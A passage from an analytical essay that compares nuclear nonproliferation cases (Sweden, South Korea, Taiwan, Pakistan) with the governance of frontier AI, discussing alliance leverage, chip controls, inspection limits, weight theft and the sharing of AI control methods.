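|---|---|---|---|
| Main period of weapons work | Late 1940s to 1960s | 1970s | Late 1960s to 1988, with interruptions |
| Security guarantee | No formal alliance, but officials expected Western help in a war | US alliance and troops | US defence treaty until 1980, then arms sales |
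| Outside pressure | US refused to help with a bomb | US threatened the alliance and reactor finance | US demanded an end to the work |
| Domestic choice | Probably decisive | Secondary | Secondary |

Sweden's governing Social Democrats were divided over nuclear weapons, and the party's women's federation campaigned against them. Military leaders who had wanted the weapons began to worry that the cost would leave too little for aircraft and other conventional forces. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. The expectation of American help in a war made this easier, but Swedish politicians had openly debated whether to build the weapons for more than a decade.

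Doubts about American protection helped to start South Korea's nuclear weapons programme. The United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971, and President Park Chung Hee sought a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American intelligence followed the programme, and a National Security Archive collection includes documents about it. Washington threatened both the alliance and the financing of a nuclear power station. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French plant the next year, though some related work continued.

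Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. The work stopped under American pressure in the late 1970s but later resumed. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear energy institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan close the research reactor that could have produced plutonium.

These cases support the claim that secure access to American AI would discourage allies from building rival models. They also suggest that Washington could stop an allied project by threatening to withhold chips. Both claims assume that the ally needs the United States more than it needs the project, and that Washington cares enough about stopping the project to put pressure on the ally. Pakistan is a counterexample. The United States cut most aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's nuclear programme, but resumed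 it in 1981 because it wanted help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

### How closely AI resembles nuclear weapons

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) concludes that nuclear-style governance may suit AI if AI is very dangerous, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that outsiders can monitor. Recent papers disagree most about the monitoring.

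In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could see, and that inspectors could distinguish it from most civilian AI. They base this on earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe. But in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors can't check military uses without learning commercial and military secrets. The two pairs are partly discussing different agreements, since Katzke and Futerman want to control only the most advanced projects.

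Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". They expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Katzke and Futerman accept that such progress would make control harder. The modest training compute of most 2026 Claude models suggests that this progress is already under way, but leading labs' experiments still need enough chips that monitoring them will remain useful for some years.

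AI's civilian uses create a further problem. Vaynman and Volpe explain that countries accepted nuclear inspections partly because inspecting a power station reveals little about conventional military strength. Inspecting a data centre might expose the secrets of banks, weapons designers and hundreds of other customers. Giving up frontier AI could also be harder than giving up the bomb. Sweden could do the latter and keep its nuclear power stations, but a country that stopped building frontier models might lose economic benefits unless someone guaranteed it access.

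Governments ran the early bomb programmes and could cancel them, while companies now own most frontier labs and want to sell as widely as possible. This difference is limited, because the American government can control private labs when it wants to, as its June order to Anthropic showed. A middle power that hosts only a foreign company's data centre has much less to offer in a treaty, because it can't promise what the company will do elsewhere.

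The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how easily AI models can be copied. The Soviet Union stole plans from the Manhattan Project through Klaus Fuchs and other spies, but it still had to build reactors and factories to make plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them. A spy in a foreign data centre could therefore do more damage than Fuchs did, and no treaty could recall weights that a national lab had published.

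Bargaining may depend most on how long the leader's advantage lasts. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a RAND argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI leads to be short, and Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear rival. If they are right, the great powers might eventually become vulnerable to each other in a similar way, though this may never happen if AI systems that do AI research increase the leader's advantage.

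Katzke and Futerman think a rival might attack before that happened. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and decided against it, but Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. A frontier lab in a country without nuclear weapons might be more likely to be attacked than one in the United States.

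The most encouraging precedent is that the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share methods for controlling AI in the same way, since nobody benefits when a rival loses control. These methods are easy to copy, which is an advantage here, and a British or Japanese institute could contribute to them without building a frontier model. But a study by Ding, cited by Hatz, found that countries need more trust to share complex safety technology, because it can reveal other secrets.

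### How much weight the cases can bear

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, as a source of ideas about deterrence, examples of failure and precedents for bold proposals. But a failure is a useful warning only if its cause is also present in AI. For example, the difficulty of verifying weapons transfers in 1958 is weak evidence about whether inspectors could count chips today.

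About thirty countries have at least explored building nuclear weapons, and ten have built them. This section includes Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan because they stopped, so they can't show how often pressure or guarantees work. The cases also aren't independent, because the same two superpowers influenced all of them. And since there was only one NPT, there is no way to test whether Washington and Moscow would have written a similar treaty a few years later without Aiken.

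Ireland's campaign shows that a small country can prepare an agreement that superpowers later adopt, and Britain's shows that an excluded ally can regain access. Neither case shows how likely a country is to repeat that success with AI. A government deciding whether to fund a frontier lab would learn more from its chip supply, its researchers and the current gap between models, all of which it can measure.
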